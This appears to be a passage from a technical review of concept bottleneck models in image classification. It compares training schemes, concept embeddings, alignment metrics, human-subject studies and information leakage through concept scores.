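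Saralajew and colleagues measured the conflict between predicting concepts and predicting species in a network that computes each concept score from a 33-by-33-pixel patch. When trained on concepts alone, the network predicted concepts with 90.4% accuracy, and a linear classifier identified the species from its concept scores with 42.8% accuracy. Adding the task loss raised species accuracy to 55.0% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%.

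However, removing the task loss doesn't keep species information out of the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, on concepts alone, and a linear classifier could still identify the species from its scores with 72.1% accuracy. With voted labels, any feature that identifies the species also helps to predict the concepts. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy from sequential training, 72.09% with 16 concepts and 73.75% with 112, and calls the procedure a "zero-leakage protocol". That name seems too strong, given how much species information can enter through the concept labels.

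### When a concept loss helps

Predicting through concepts can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. The bird task showed no comparable reduction, and joint training was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce.

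Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the k concepts are a noisy linear function of d inputs, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. As the number of examples grows, the extra error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a direct model, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the label, σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts, and "extra" means beyond the error that noise makes unavoidable. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a label noise of 4 and a concept noise of 1, the ratio is at most 0.21. With the two noise levels swapped, the limit is 0.80. The advantage is therefore largest when there are few concepts and their labels are cleaner than the task labels. But the analysis assumes that the concepts determine the label apart from noise, so it can't represent the loss from an incomplete set.

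The knee task comes close to this ideal, because radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade. Even so, training a bottleneck takes fewer images but more labels. Labeling a quarter of the X-rays with ten concepts and a grade takes 11 labels per image, which is 2.75 times as many labels in total as grading the full set. This is worthwhile if taking another X-ray is expensive and a doctor is already looking at each one.

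The other benefit comes when the data shift but the concepts stay valid. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The standard network scored 37.3%, while the three bottlenecks scored between 50.4% and 51.8%. If 20 species have black wings, a network sees black wings against 20 kinds of background in training, so the background predicts the concept poorly even though it predicts the species perfectly.

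An accuracy of about 50% is still far below the 76 to 80% on ordinary photographs. The concept predictions were also worse. The joint model got about 7.7 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird, compared with 3.5 on ordinary photographs, and these errors were apparently enough to make many species predictions wrong.

In a similar test, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, gave the birds coloured backgrounds that matched the species 80% of the time in training and 30% in testing. The joint bottleneck scored 32.9% and the standard network 27.7%, with uncertainties of about 3 points each. When the shortcut was hair colour in CelebA, joint training again helped, but independent and sequential training did no better than the standard network. Concepts also didn't help much against snow, blur and other damage to the image, where the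 joint bottleneck averaged 63.4% and the standard network 63.3%. Snow makes the wing hard to see, so there is little reason to expect the network to still predict wing concepts accurately.

### Concept embeddings

The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recovers accuracy by giving each concept a vector instead of a single number. For every image, the network computes a vector ĉ⁺ for the concept being present, a vector ĉ⁻ for its being absent, and a probability p of presence. The final classifier receives the mixture

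ĉ = pĉ⁺ + (1 − p)ĉ⁻

for each concept. If ĉ⁺ = (3, 1), ĉ⁻ = (0, 2) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (0.3, 1.9). An expert who sees that the concept is present sets p to 1, and the mixture becomes (3, 1). In training, the method makes such corrections at random with a probability of 0.25, so that the classifier learns to respond to them. The training loss is otherwise the same weighted sum as in a joint bottleneck.

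On the CelebA task with two missing attributes, this model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, it beat bottlenecks with one number per concept by up to 45 points. All the models recognised the concepts about equally well, so better concept recognition doesn't explain these gains.

The vectors probably carry extra information. Both ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ depend on the image, so two birds with p = 1 for "white wings" can have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). An explanation based on p would be the same for both birds, but the classifier could tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the "white wings" vectors of birds of the same species lie close together. They also trained a model on only 28 of the bird concepts, and a linear classifier could then predict the other 84 from the model's vectors with 94.3%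 accuracy. They see this as a sign of interpretable representations, but it also means that a vector named after one concept contains a good deal of information about others.

Saralajew and colleagues measured the size of this extra channel. Their concept embedding model identified the species correctly in 76.9% of cases. A linear classifier scored 69.7% when given only the concept probabilities and 75.0% when given the full vectors. When they trained on the workers' own labels instead of voted ones, the model scored 67.5%, the classifier using probabilities 52.2%, and the classifier using full vectors 68.6%. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered a concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

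Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. If the concept set has gaps, good predictions may require the extra information, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless. But someone who reads only the probabilities will miss part of the reason for the prediction.

### Coop-CBM and the orthogonality loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou keep one number per concept and add a second label prediction during training. Their coop-CBM predicts the label once from the concepts, as usual, and once directly from the features that also feed the concept units. The second prediction plays no part in the final answer, but its loss trains the shared layers to pick out features that are useful for the task. A further term, the concept orthogonal loss, is meant to separate the concepts in latent space. The total is

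αL_concept + βL_direct + L_task + γL_orthogonal

where α, β and γ are weights. The table gives accuracy in percent on CUB, on animal photographs (AwA2) and on cancer cell images (TIL).

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | TIL | CUB concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.3 | 96.2 | 51.1 | not applicable |
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0 | 94.9 | 47.4 | 96.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 93.2 |
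| Concept embedding model | 82.5 | 96.2 | 51.3 | 94.8 |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6 | 96.6 | 53.4 | 93.9 |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1 | 97.0 | 54.2 | 97.3 |

Coop-CBM closed the accuracy gap to the standard network on all three datasets, but more accurate concept predictions account for little of the improvement. Compared with joint training on CUB, the direct label prediction raised task accuracy by 3.5 points and concept accuracy by only 0.7. Adding the orthogonal loss then raised concept accuracy by 3.4 points and task accuracy by only 0.5. The direct prediction probably improved task accuracy by putting more information about the species into the concept scores, which is close to what Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou say they intended.

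They tested for leakage by rounding each concept prediction to 0 or 1 at test time. Accuracy on CUB fell only from 83.6% to 83.0%, so the model wasn't relying much on fine differences, such as between 0.8 and 0.9. But rounding can't remove all leakage. Their concept accuracy of up to 97% suggests that they used voted labels, since Saralajew and colleagues' models reached only about 80% on the workers' own labels. With voted labels, a network can recognise the species by any means and output that species' list of concepts. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, the list still identifies the species after rounding.

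The orthogonal loss may strengthen this effect. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou describe it as giving different concepts different directions, but the printed formula compares photographs. For two photographs whose feature vectors have cosine s and whose labels agree on m of k concepts, it adds up to

−ms + μ(k − m)|s|

plus a constant, where μ is a weight. Two photographs of one species agree on all 112 voted labels, so this becomes −112s, and training only ever pulls them together. If photographs of two different species agree on 90 concepts and μ is 5, the result for positive s is 20s, and training pushes them toward a right angle. The loss therefore helps to group photographs by species, whether or not the network has found the individual concepts.

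### A loss or an architecture

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the free network with a concept loss was the most accurate model on birds, at 83.8%, and it also beat the standard network on knee X-rays. A concept loss by itself can thus improve accuracy, perhaps because concept labels provide additional information about each image. However, although the loss trains this network's last layer to make the concepts predictable, the network doesn't compute the label from its concept predictions, so editing them doesn't change the label.

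De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would rather build networks that process time series from parts that cannot break a known rule than penalise the networks for breaking it. In their example, an engineer who monitors equipment thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress and wear, and may know that more thermal stress never reduces wear. A developer could penalise predictions that break this rule, but De Felice and colleagues argue that such auxiliary losses give only "limited guarantees" in a network flexible enough to compute almost anything.

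Suppose predicted wear is w times thermal stress plus other terms, and the rule is that the weight on thermal stress can't be negative. A penalty on negative w discourages the model from breaking this rule, while using w² as the weight makes breaking it impossible for any input. But a rigid architecture may be unable to fit the data when the rule is wrong or incomplete. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge this loss of flexibility, and they present their argument as a position, without an experiment comparing the two approaches.

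Even in a bottleneck, the developer relies on a concept loss to make the unit called "thermal stress" represent thermal stress, and the bird experiments show that a unit may match its name only loosely. The architecture is still useful because an auditor knows that all the information must pass through the bottleneck.

De Felice and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability overstated, citing concept embeddings and extra pathways around the concepts as ways to recover accuracy. Both remedies relax the requirement to predict only through concepts, so they are weak evidence that a model can meet that requirement without losing accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects to extra pathways because they relax this requirement, and instead trains the bottleneck to imitate an opaque teacher network. This may help the classifier make better use of the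 concepts, but it can't supply information that the concept scores lack.

### How large the gap is now

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, used matched training protocols to compare several concept bottleneck models with a black box, a model trained only to predict the class. "Hard" models round each concept prediction to 0 or 1, and "soft" ones don't. ProbCBM represents uncertainty about each concept, IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained with interventions in mind, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another. The table gives class accuracy in percent.

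| Model | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.9 | 89.3 |
| Independent, hard | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| Independent, soft | 63.9 | 85.2 |
| Joint, hard | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| Joint, soft | 70.8 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 | 88.0 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 | 88.4 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 | 88.4 |

Models that predict through concepts are 16 to 28 points less accurate than the black box on birds, but only 1 to 6 points less accurate on animals. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, the black box scored 86.6%, soft joint training 79.7% and ProbCBM 86.3%. Galliamov and colleagues narrowed several of these gaps by limiting how much information about the image the concepts retain, though their best model on birds was still 14 points below the black box.

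The bird figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou found a gap of about 2 points between joint training and a standard network. Here the gap is 21 points, because the black box is almost 10 points better than theirs and the joint bottleneck is more than 9 points worse. Differences in the underlying networks and training settings must account for much of this, so neither gap is a reliable estimate of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses in general. Galliamov and colleagues also designed their protocol mainly to compare each bottleneck with its own improved version, so their comparison with the black box is looser.

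The accuracy gap can nearly vanish when the method selects the concepts itself. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts without manual concept labels, and it matched its black-box teacher on most of six image datasets. It did better than the teacher on flowers and came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, although the skin-lesion teacher was weak. A doctor who needs the model to use the signs in a clinical guideline can't choose concepts this freely, and may have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

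Few existing datasets have concept labels, so it is difficult to say how much of this loss in accuracy is avoidable. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generate artificial datasets in which researchers can vary the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels separately. If accuracy recovers when the labels are clean and the concept set is complete, the loss came from the data, and a new architecture would have been the wrong fix.

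## How is alignment measured, and when does a good score mislead?

Researchers use "alignment" for several properties. A score may measure whether the activations contain a concept, whether a direction matches it, whether the output depends on it, or whether people recognise it. A network can do well on one of these and badly on another, and training can raise a score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

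### Detecting a concept

The simplest measure is concept accuracy, the share of yes-or-no concept predictions that are correct. A high score can mislead when most concepts are absent from most images. If a dataset has ten concepts and each image shows two, a network that always answers "absent" is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on present and absent concepts, gives the same network 50%.

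Chen and colleagues evaluated the axes in concept whitening by their purity, the fraction of pairs in which an image with the concept scores higher than one without it. If two striped images score 5 and 2 on the axis for stripes and two plain ones score 4 and 1, the striped image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the purity is 0.75. Purity needs no threshold, and a concept's rarity doesn't distort it. But like concept accuracy, it is reliable only if the labels are.

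Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid labels by measuring whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. They find the pixels responsible for the concept's activation, average a separate network's features over those pixels, and compare these averages across images using cosine similarity. Their C²-score subtracts the result for a concept placed at random, so a concept with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.4 if random placement gives 0.2. The concepts in their model scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual units of the network it builds on. However, the score doesn't measure whether a concept matches its name, so a unit the developer had named "husky" would score well even if it always responded to snow.

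### Comparing directions

Another measure is the cosine similarity between a learned direction and the correct one. Dreyer and colleagues used it in tests where they added artefacts to the data. Researchers rarely know the correct direction outside such tests and synthetic data.

The direction that recovers a concept from the activations can differ from the direction in which the concept moves them, so a low cosine doesn't always mean that the network detects the concept poorly. If one unit computes c + 10n and another computes n, where c is the concept and n is noise, (1, −10) recovers c perfectly, but its cosine with (1, 0), the direction in which c moves the activations, is only 0.10. A high cosine doesn't guarantee correct answers either. If the threshold for "striped" is 2 and every new image scores one point too high, a plain image that should score 1.5 scores 2.5 and counts as striped,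 even though the direction is exactly right.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures with task accuracy. Building a post-hoc bottleneck involves freezing a trained network, fitting directions in its activations to score concepts, and training a final classifier on those scores. Because the network is frozen, the study tests the measures rather than the effect of a concept loss on a network. The paper calls concept scores faithful if they match the true concepts in the task's images, whereas an explanation is usually called faithful if it describes what determines the output.

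They first replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions.

For example, let the activations be (a, b), and suppose the original network used a − b to choose the class. If two meaningless "concepts" are defined as p = a + 2b and q = 3a − b, they together determine the original activations, and the final classifier can still compute a − b as (3q − 2p)/7, whatever the concepts are named. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible when the original classifier is linear and the activations lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than there are random directions.

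The main experiment used the synthetic Elements dataset because its true concepts are known. The researchers trained a network to identify objects in images that contained several, then froze it. The new task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They fitted the concept directions in two ways.

In the first, the concept labels were correct but the images varied. One set came from the task. Two showed several objects per image, with either all of them or at least one having the concept. A fourth contained visually different material, such as abstract patterns. In the second, the images came from the task but the labels were unreliable. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, which can match images to words, each supplied a set of labels. For comparison, another set had the true labels with a random 25% changed to wrong ones.

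The table gives the average cosine similarity between the fitted and true directions, then four accuracies in percent. "Own labels" is accuracy on the data used to fit the directions. The last two columns give task accuracy, first with a trained final classifier and then with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Source of the concepts | Cosine | Own labels | True concepts in task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
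|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 0.96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, first set | 0.97 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, second set | 0.57 | 82 | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Different material | 0.47 | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| 25% random errors | 0.02 | 75 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP labels | 0.05 | 79 | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 85 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.02 | 74 | 85 | 100 | 4 |

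The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row. It can learn what the concept scores respond to, so if the score for "red" rises with triangles, the classifier uses it as evidence of a triangle. The correct rule uses the "red" score as a measure of red, as a person reading the explanation would. With directions from the different material, this rule classified only 21% of the images correctly.

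High concept accuracy can also mislead. With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy was 85%, but the correct rule scored 4%, little better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the concepts at all. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so many of the correct predictions were probably "absent".

The cosine can also mislead. It was 0.02 for both the model with Grounding DINO's labels and the model with random errors, although the second recognised the concepts almost perfectly. In the first set with several objects, the cosine was 0.97 but concept accuracy was only 70%. The correct rule still scored 99% there, which suggests the scores had shifted relative to their thresholds while the right shape or colour remained the highest-scoring one.

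Random errors did little harm because they tend to cancel. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, at the directions fitted to the unreliable labels, the gradient of the true concept loss is proportional to

average of (given label − true label) × activation

Suppose a unit has activation 1 for two images of water and 0 for two others. If both water images are wrongly labeled as containing a boat, the average of label error times activation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the fitted direction for "boat" partly represents water. If one water image is wrongly labeled as containing a boat and the other has a boat that the label omits, the average is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.

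They propose a check for each kind of error. The first is to train a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1.8 when it is wrong 5% of the time. Across pairs of the four Elements image sets, the correlation between this distance and the rise in concept errors was above 0.9. This is useful because the check needs no concept labels for the task, but four synthetic datasets are a narrow basis for the result.

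The second check measures how strongly the label errors correlate with the activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues rank Grounding DINO as the best source of labels by this criterion. But under the correct rule, its model did far worse than the other two. The correlation doesn't account for the size of the errors, which also matters in their theory. Computing it also requires true concept labels, which a developer could use to test the concepts directly.

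### Testing whether the output uses a concept

Sensitivity scores measure how the output responds to very small changes in a concept. Deletion tests make larger changes by removing concepts from the activations in order of supposed importance, and record how fast accuracy falls.

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the area above the accuracy curve as the score. If removing three concepts in rank order lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, then 20%, then 0%, the score is 0.60. If accuracy falls to 90%, 60% and 0% instead, the score is 0.33, because the concepts ranked first mattered less. An insertion test starts from a blank activation vector and adds the concepts back.

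A method that breaks a trained network's activations down into concepts can reproduce those activations closely and still miss what the classifier relies on. In a test of three such methods with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, ICE reproduced the activations most accurately, with an error of 0.296, compared with 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE. The ranking reversed on deletion scores, which were 0.484 for ICE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.891 for FACE. When the network classified images of trains from CRAFT's copy of their activations, its accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

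A steep fall in accuracy can also mislead. Removing a concept may produce activations unlike those of any real image, and this alone may make the network fail. The fall may also come from removing concepts that contribute to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped suddenly after they deleted only a few concepts, and traced the drop to a small group of this kind. When they repeated the test with those concepts left in place, their measure of importance still did better than the alternatives.

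An intervention is more demanding, because it sets a concept to a chosen value and checks whether the output changes as expected. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with a network that detects manipulated faces. They split each image's activations into a neutral base and amounts of 16 concepts, then combined the base of one image with the amounts from another:

new activations = base of image 1 + Σ (amount of concept i in image 2) × (direction of concept i)

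If the base of image 1 is (1, 2) and image 2 contains 4 units of a concept with direction (1, 0), combining them gives (5, 2). The detector gave mixtures made this way the same answer as image 2 in 87.34% of cases. Because the only possible answers are real and fake, many pairs would have matched without any mixing. If half of the pairs already matched and stayed that way, about 75% of the rest switched to image 2's answer.

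Vanian and colleagues also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing concepts. They chose the changes to favour the correct answer, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. It is good evidence that these directions can control the output, but it doesn't test whether each direction represents the concept it is named after.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes a system that classifies an image from a written caption. On the 20 flower classes that the system most often got wrong, adding one highly ranked concept of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8%. The added concept hints at the answer, so some improvement is unsurprising. A useful comparison would add a concept from a wrong class and check whether the prediction moves toward that class.

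Developers have to test how each concept bottleneck model responds to interventions, because Koh and colleagues found that the response depends on the model's architecture as well as its training method.

### When training has optimised the score

A concept loss rewards any change that lowers it, including changes the developer didn't intend. For example, a network trained to be insensitive to an inaccurate concept direction can score perfectly and still depend on the concept.

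In the Elements results, scoring directions against the labels they were fitted to gave a misleading ranking. Directions fitted to DINOv3's labels scored 85% on this measure, compared with 75% for those fitted to randomly corrupted labels. But the DINOv3 directions scored 58% against the true concepts, compared with 98% for the corrupted-label directions.

Bhusal and colleagues found that giving a trained score too much weight can worsen other scores. Their method penalises the difference between the network's predictions from the original activations and from a copy built from concepts. On ImageNet, a small weight on this penalty improved the deletion and insertion scores, which the method doesn't optimise directly, but weights of 1,000 or more sharply reduced them. They suggest that with so many classes, it is hard for the optimiser to match the full set of predicted probabilities.

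Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested whether training for one kind of alignment also produces another. They collected the embeddings (activation vectors) that three existing image networks produced for ImageNet photographs and trained sparse autoencoders on them, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. A sparse autoencoder encodes each vector as a list of concept strengths, most of them zero, and decodes the list back into the vector.

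Translation and concept consistency are different properties. Translation means that a decoder for network B can turn network A's list of concepts into B's embedding of the same image. Concept consistency means that the two lists match. Suppose B's decoder computes 2z₁ + 2z₂ from a list (z₁, z₂). If A's list for a photograph is (3, 0) and B's is (0, 3), both decode to 6, so the translation is perfect even though the lists indicate different concepts.

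In theory, the two properties imply each other if the autoencoders reproduce the embeddings and different lists never decode to the same vector. In practice, a high score on one did not guarantee a high score on the other. The table gives scores for both, where higher is better. Every version also trained the autoencoders to reproduce their inputs.

| Additional training objective | Translation | Concept consistency |
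|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Cycle consistency | 0.072 | 0.000 |

Training for consistency left translation almost the same as training without any alignment objective. Training for translation improved consistency a little, but far less than training for consistency did.

Cycle consistency, a common substitute, translates an embedding from A to B and back and compares the result with the original. It is attractive because it needs no matching pairs of inputs. The model trained on translation alone translated well but had a cycle score of only 0.121, while every other model scored between 0.4 and 0.6, including those with no alignment at all. A developer who chose a model by this score would have rejected one of the better ones.

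Dhimoila and colleagues got the best results by matching the overall distributions of embeddings and concept lists while applying the translation and consistency losses to only one in 100 matched pairs. This combination scored 0.732 for translation and 0.795 for consistency.

A score can also hide a failure when it combines the model's parts instead of testing each one. A crosscoder, another kind of concept model, adds the lists from all networks into one shared list, so the lists agree by construction. Its consistency score was 0.794, but it fell to zero when Dhimoila and colleagues tested each network's own list.

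One study tested its alignment score with people, who saw images that strongly activate a concept in one network and chose which of two sets of images matched it in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times higher for concepts with high alignment scores than for those with low scores. If people were right 60% of the time on low-scoring concepts, they would be right about 69% of the time on high-scoring ones. The score tracks something people can see, but not closely enough to replace human judgments.

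The easiest independent check on a network trained with a concept loss is to measure the concept on labelled images not used in training, including some from another source, which may lack the same shortcuts. The developer can also re-estimate the concept's direction in the trained network with a different method, and train a version with random directions to see how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts. Intervening on a concept that the loss did not target is also useful, because the output should change only as much as that concept warrants.

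### Studies with people

Naming studies test whether people see the same thing in a concept. In the study that *ConEx* (2026) describes, participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching explanation from five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also say which concepts they recognise and describe each in a word or two. A concept scores well if the descriptions are similar, as when three people write "stripes", "stripes" and "lines". The study also compares descriptions of different concepts, because a method shouldn't get credit for ten separate concepts if people describe them all as "fur".

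Prediction studies test whether people learn how the model behaves. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study 30 images with the model's decisions and explanations, then predict the model's answers for seven new images without explanations. Someone who gets five right scores 71%, which means little without a comparison group that saw no explanations.

Predicting a model's output is easier when people can see the explanation during the test. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested text classifiers this way, and participants predicted the output correctly 98.3% and 86.7% of the time on two datasets, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% for an older concept method. The new explanations conveyed the model's output better, but an explanation can reveal that output without helping people predict how the model will treat the next text.

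Ratings are weaker evidence. Thirty-eight volunteers rated the concepts of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues as much easier to interpret than a network's individual units, but they didn't have to predict or correct anything. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which did not involve concept models, useful explanations significantly improved people's performance, but their survey answers were no different from those of people who got empty explanations or none.

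Two studies had people make decisions using a concept bottleneck model and varied what participants could see of it. Neither study compared a network trained with a concept loss to one trained without it, so they can't show that this training makes a network easier for people to predict or correct.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that was right on 70% of them. Participants could change the model's concepts and see its diagnosis update. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

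People who changed no concepts agreed with the model's first diagnosis 81.8% of the time, more often than the diagnosis was correct. For images where someone changed a concept, agreement was 65.6%. Furby and colleagues conclude that these interventions help people calibrate their trust. But the doubt may come before the intervention, since people have more reason to change concepts when they already doubt the diagnosis.

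In the second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concepts, such as the value of the player's hand, improved their choice of moves. With the more accurate model, players who saw concepts chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the advice. The groups had about 13 people each, and the overall difference was only just significant (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Letting players change the concepts brought no significant gain.

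When Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values in automated tests, accuracy improved. But when people changed the concepts themselves, they typically changed two or three per case, sometimes just to see what would happen. In most groups their changes made the concepts more accurate, yet the model's answers usually got no better. The exception was the less accurate blackjack model, which had more concept errors to correct.

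*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on 80% of the items they saw. The table gives the participants' accuracy in percent.

| Task | No model | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Editable concepts |
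|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Birds | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

Neither group that saw concepts did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer, in either task. Concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong: people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. In the bird task, both groups that saw concepts did better than people without a model, but the group that saw only the answer did not.

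About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so. The rest mostly edited concepts that were wrong. On the bird task, they edited 33% of incorrect concepts and 5% of correct ones. Excluding the people who never edited raised the group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the group shown only the answer (p = 0.049). But this removes less active participants from only one group, so those who remained may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this can't fully explain the gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on the email task. However, effort may matter more when the task is unfamiliar, and the result needs to be replicated in a study that gives everyone a reason to interact.

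Concepts didn't increase overall trust in the model in either task. Participants who edited them were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes. The bird task also suited a bottleneck well, because it used just six concepts, and Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed all six and checked the labels by hand.

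## Can concept training create new shortcuts?

A concept loss can remove a known shortcut but introduce new problems. A unit trained to represent a concept may also encode other information, or detect the concept from the wrong part of the image, without lowering concept accuracy. A penalty meant to remove a concept may damage useful features and fail to remove the concept.

### Hiding information in a concept score

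Suppose a bottleneck model has a single concept, c, and must predict a label that also depends on an unannotated property, z. Both c and z are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they are independent. The label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Predicting the label from c alone then gives only chance accuracy (50%).

But the concept unit outputs a probability, and any value above 0.5 counts as "present". The network can use this freedom to encode z.

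| c | z | Label | Concept output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Every concept prediction here is correct. A classifier that predicts a label of 1 when the concept output lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise, is also always correct. Someone who looked only at these accuracies would conclude that the concept determines the label, although the concept alone gives no information about the label.

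The concept loss discourages this code but doesn't rule it out. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.9 give an average concept loss of 0.31, while guessing the label gives a label loss of 0.69, so in joint training the leak lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 2.2. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 encode z just as well with an average concept loss of only 0.006, so the leak lowers the total loss for λ up to about 125.

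Leakage also undermines interventions. A logit would have to be infinite to give a probability of exactly 1, so developers usually set a concept to "present" by giving its unit a high value from the training data, such as the 95th percentile. In the example, that value corresponds to a probability of 0.9. If an expert confirms that the concept is present in an image with c = 1 and z = 0, the concept output rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the predicted label changes from right to wrong. Confirming the concept in every image that contains it would cut accuracy on those images from 100% to 50%.

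### Leakage in trained bottlenecks

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. They used the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues and trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of each concept alone, which gave errors from 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors from 0.44 to 0.50, so one supposed concept did almost as well as all ten together, which had an error of 0.42.

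With sequential training, the errors were much closer to those with the true concepts, because the concept detectors are not trained on the task. They were still lower than with the true concepts for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and equal for the other. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since a continuous score can describe how narrow a joint is more finely than a doctor's grade does. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that neither joint nor sequential training makes a bottleneck work as intended, and that independent training may be the only scheme that does.

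In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They tested whether the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" could be used to tell odd digits from even ones. The test included no fours or fives, so the true concepts were always "no" and allowed only 50% accuracy, but using the predicted probabilities gave 69%.

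A classifier can also exploit concepts that have no human meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 along random planes in pixel space and called each side of a plane a concept. A classifier given the predicted probabilities of 100 such concepts told odd digits from even ones with 92.4% accuracy. The probabilities reflect an image's distance from each plane, and distances from enough planes roughly determine where the image lies in pixel space.

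Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent concepts were present. Two of the concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree the label depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from two concepts alone is 75%. A joint bottleneck with labels for only two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy. Each of its units also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Even in a model with all three concepts, each unit predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65.

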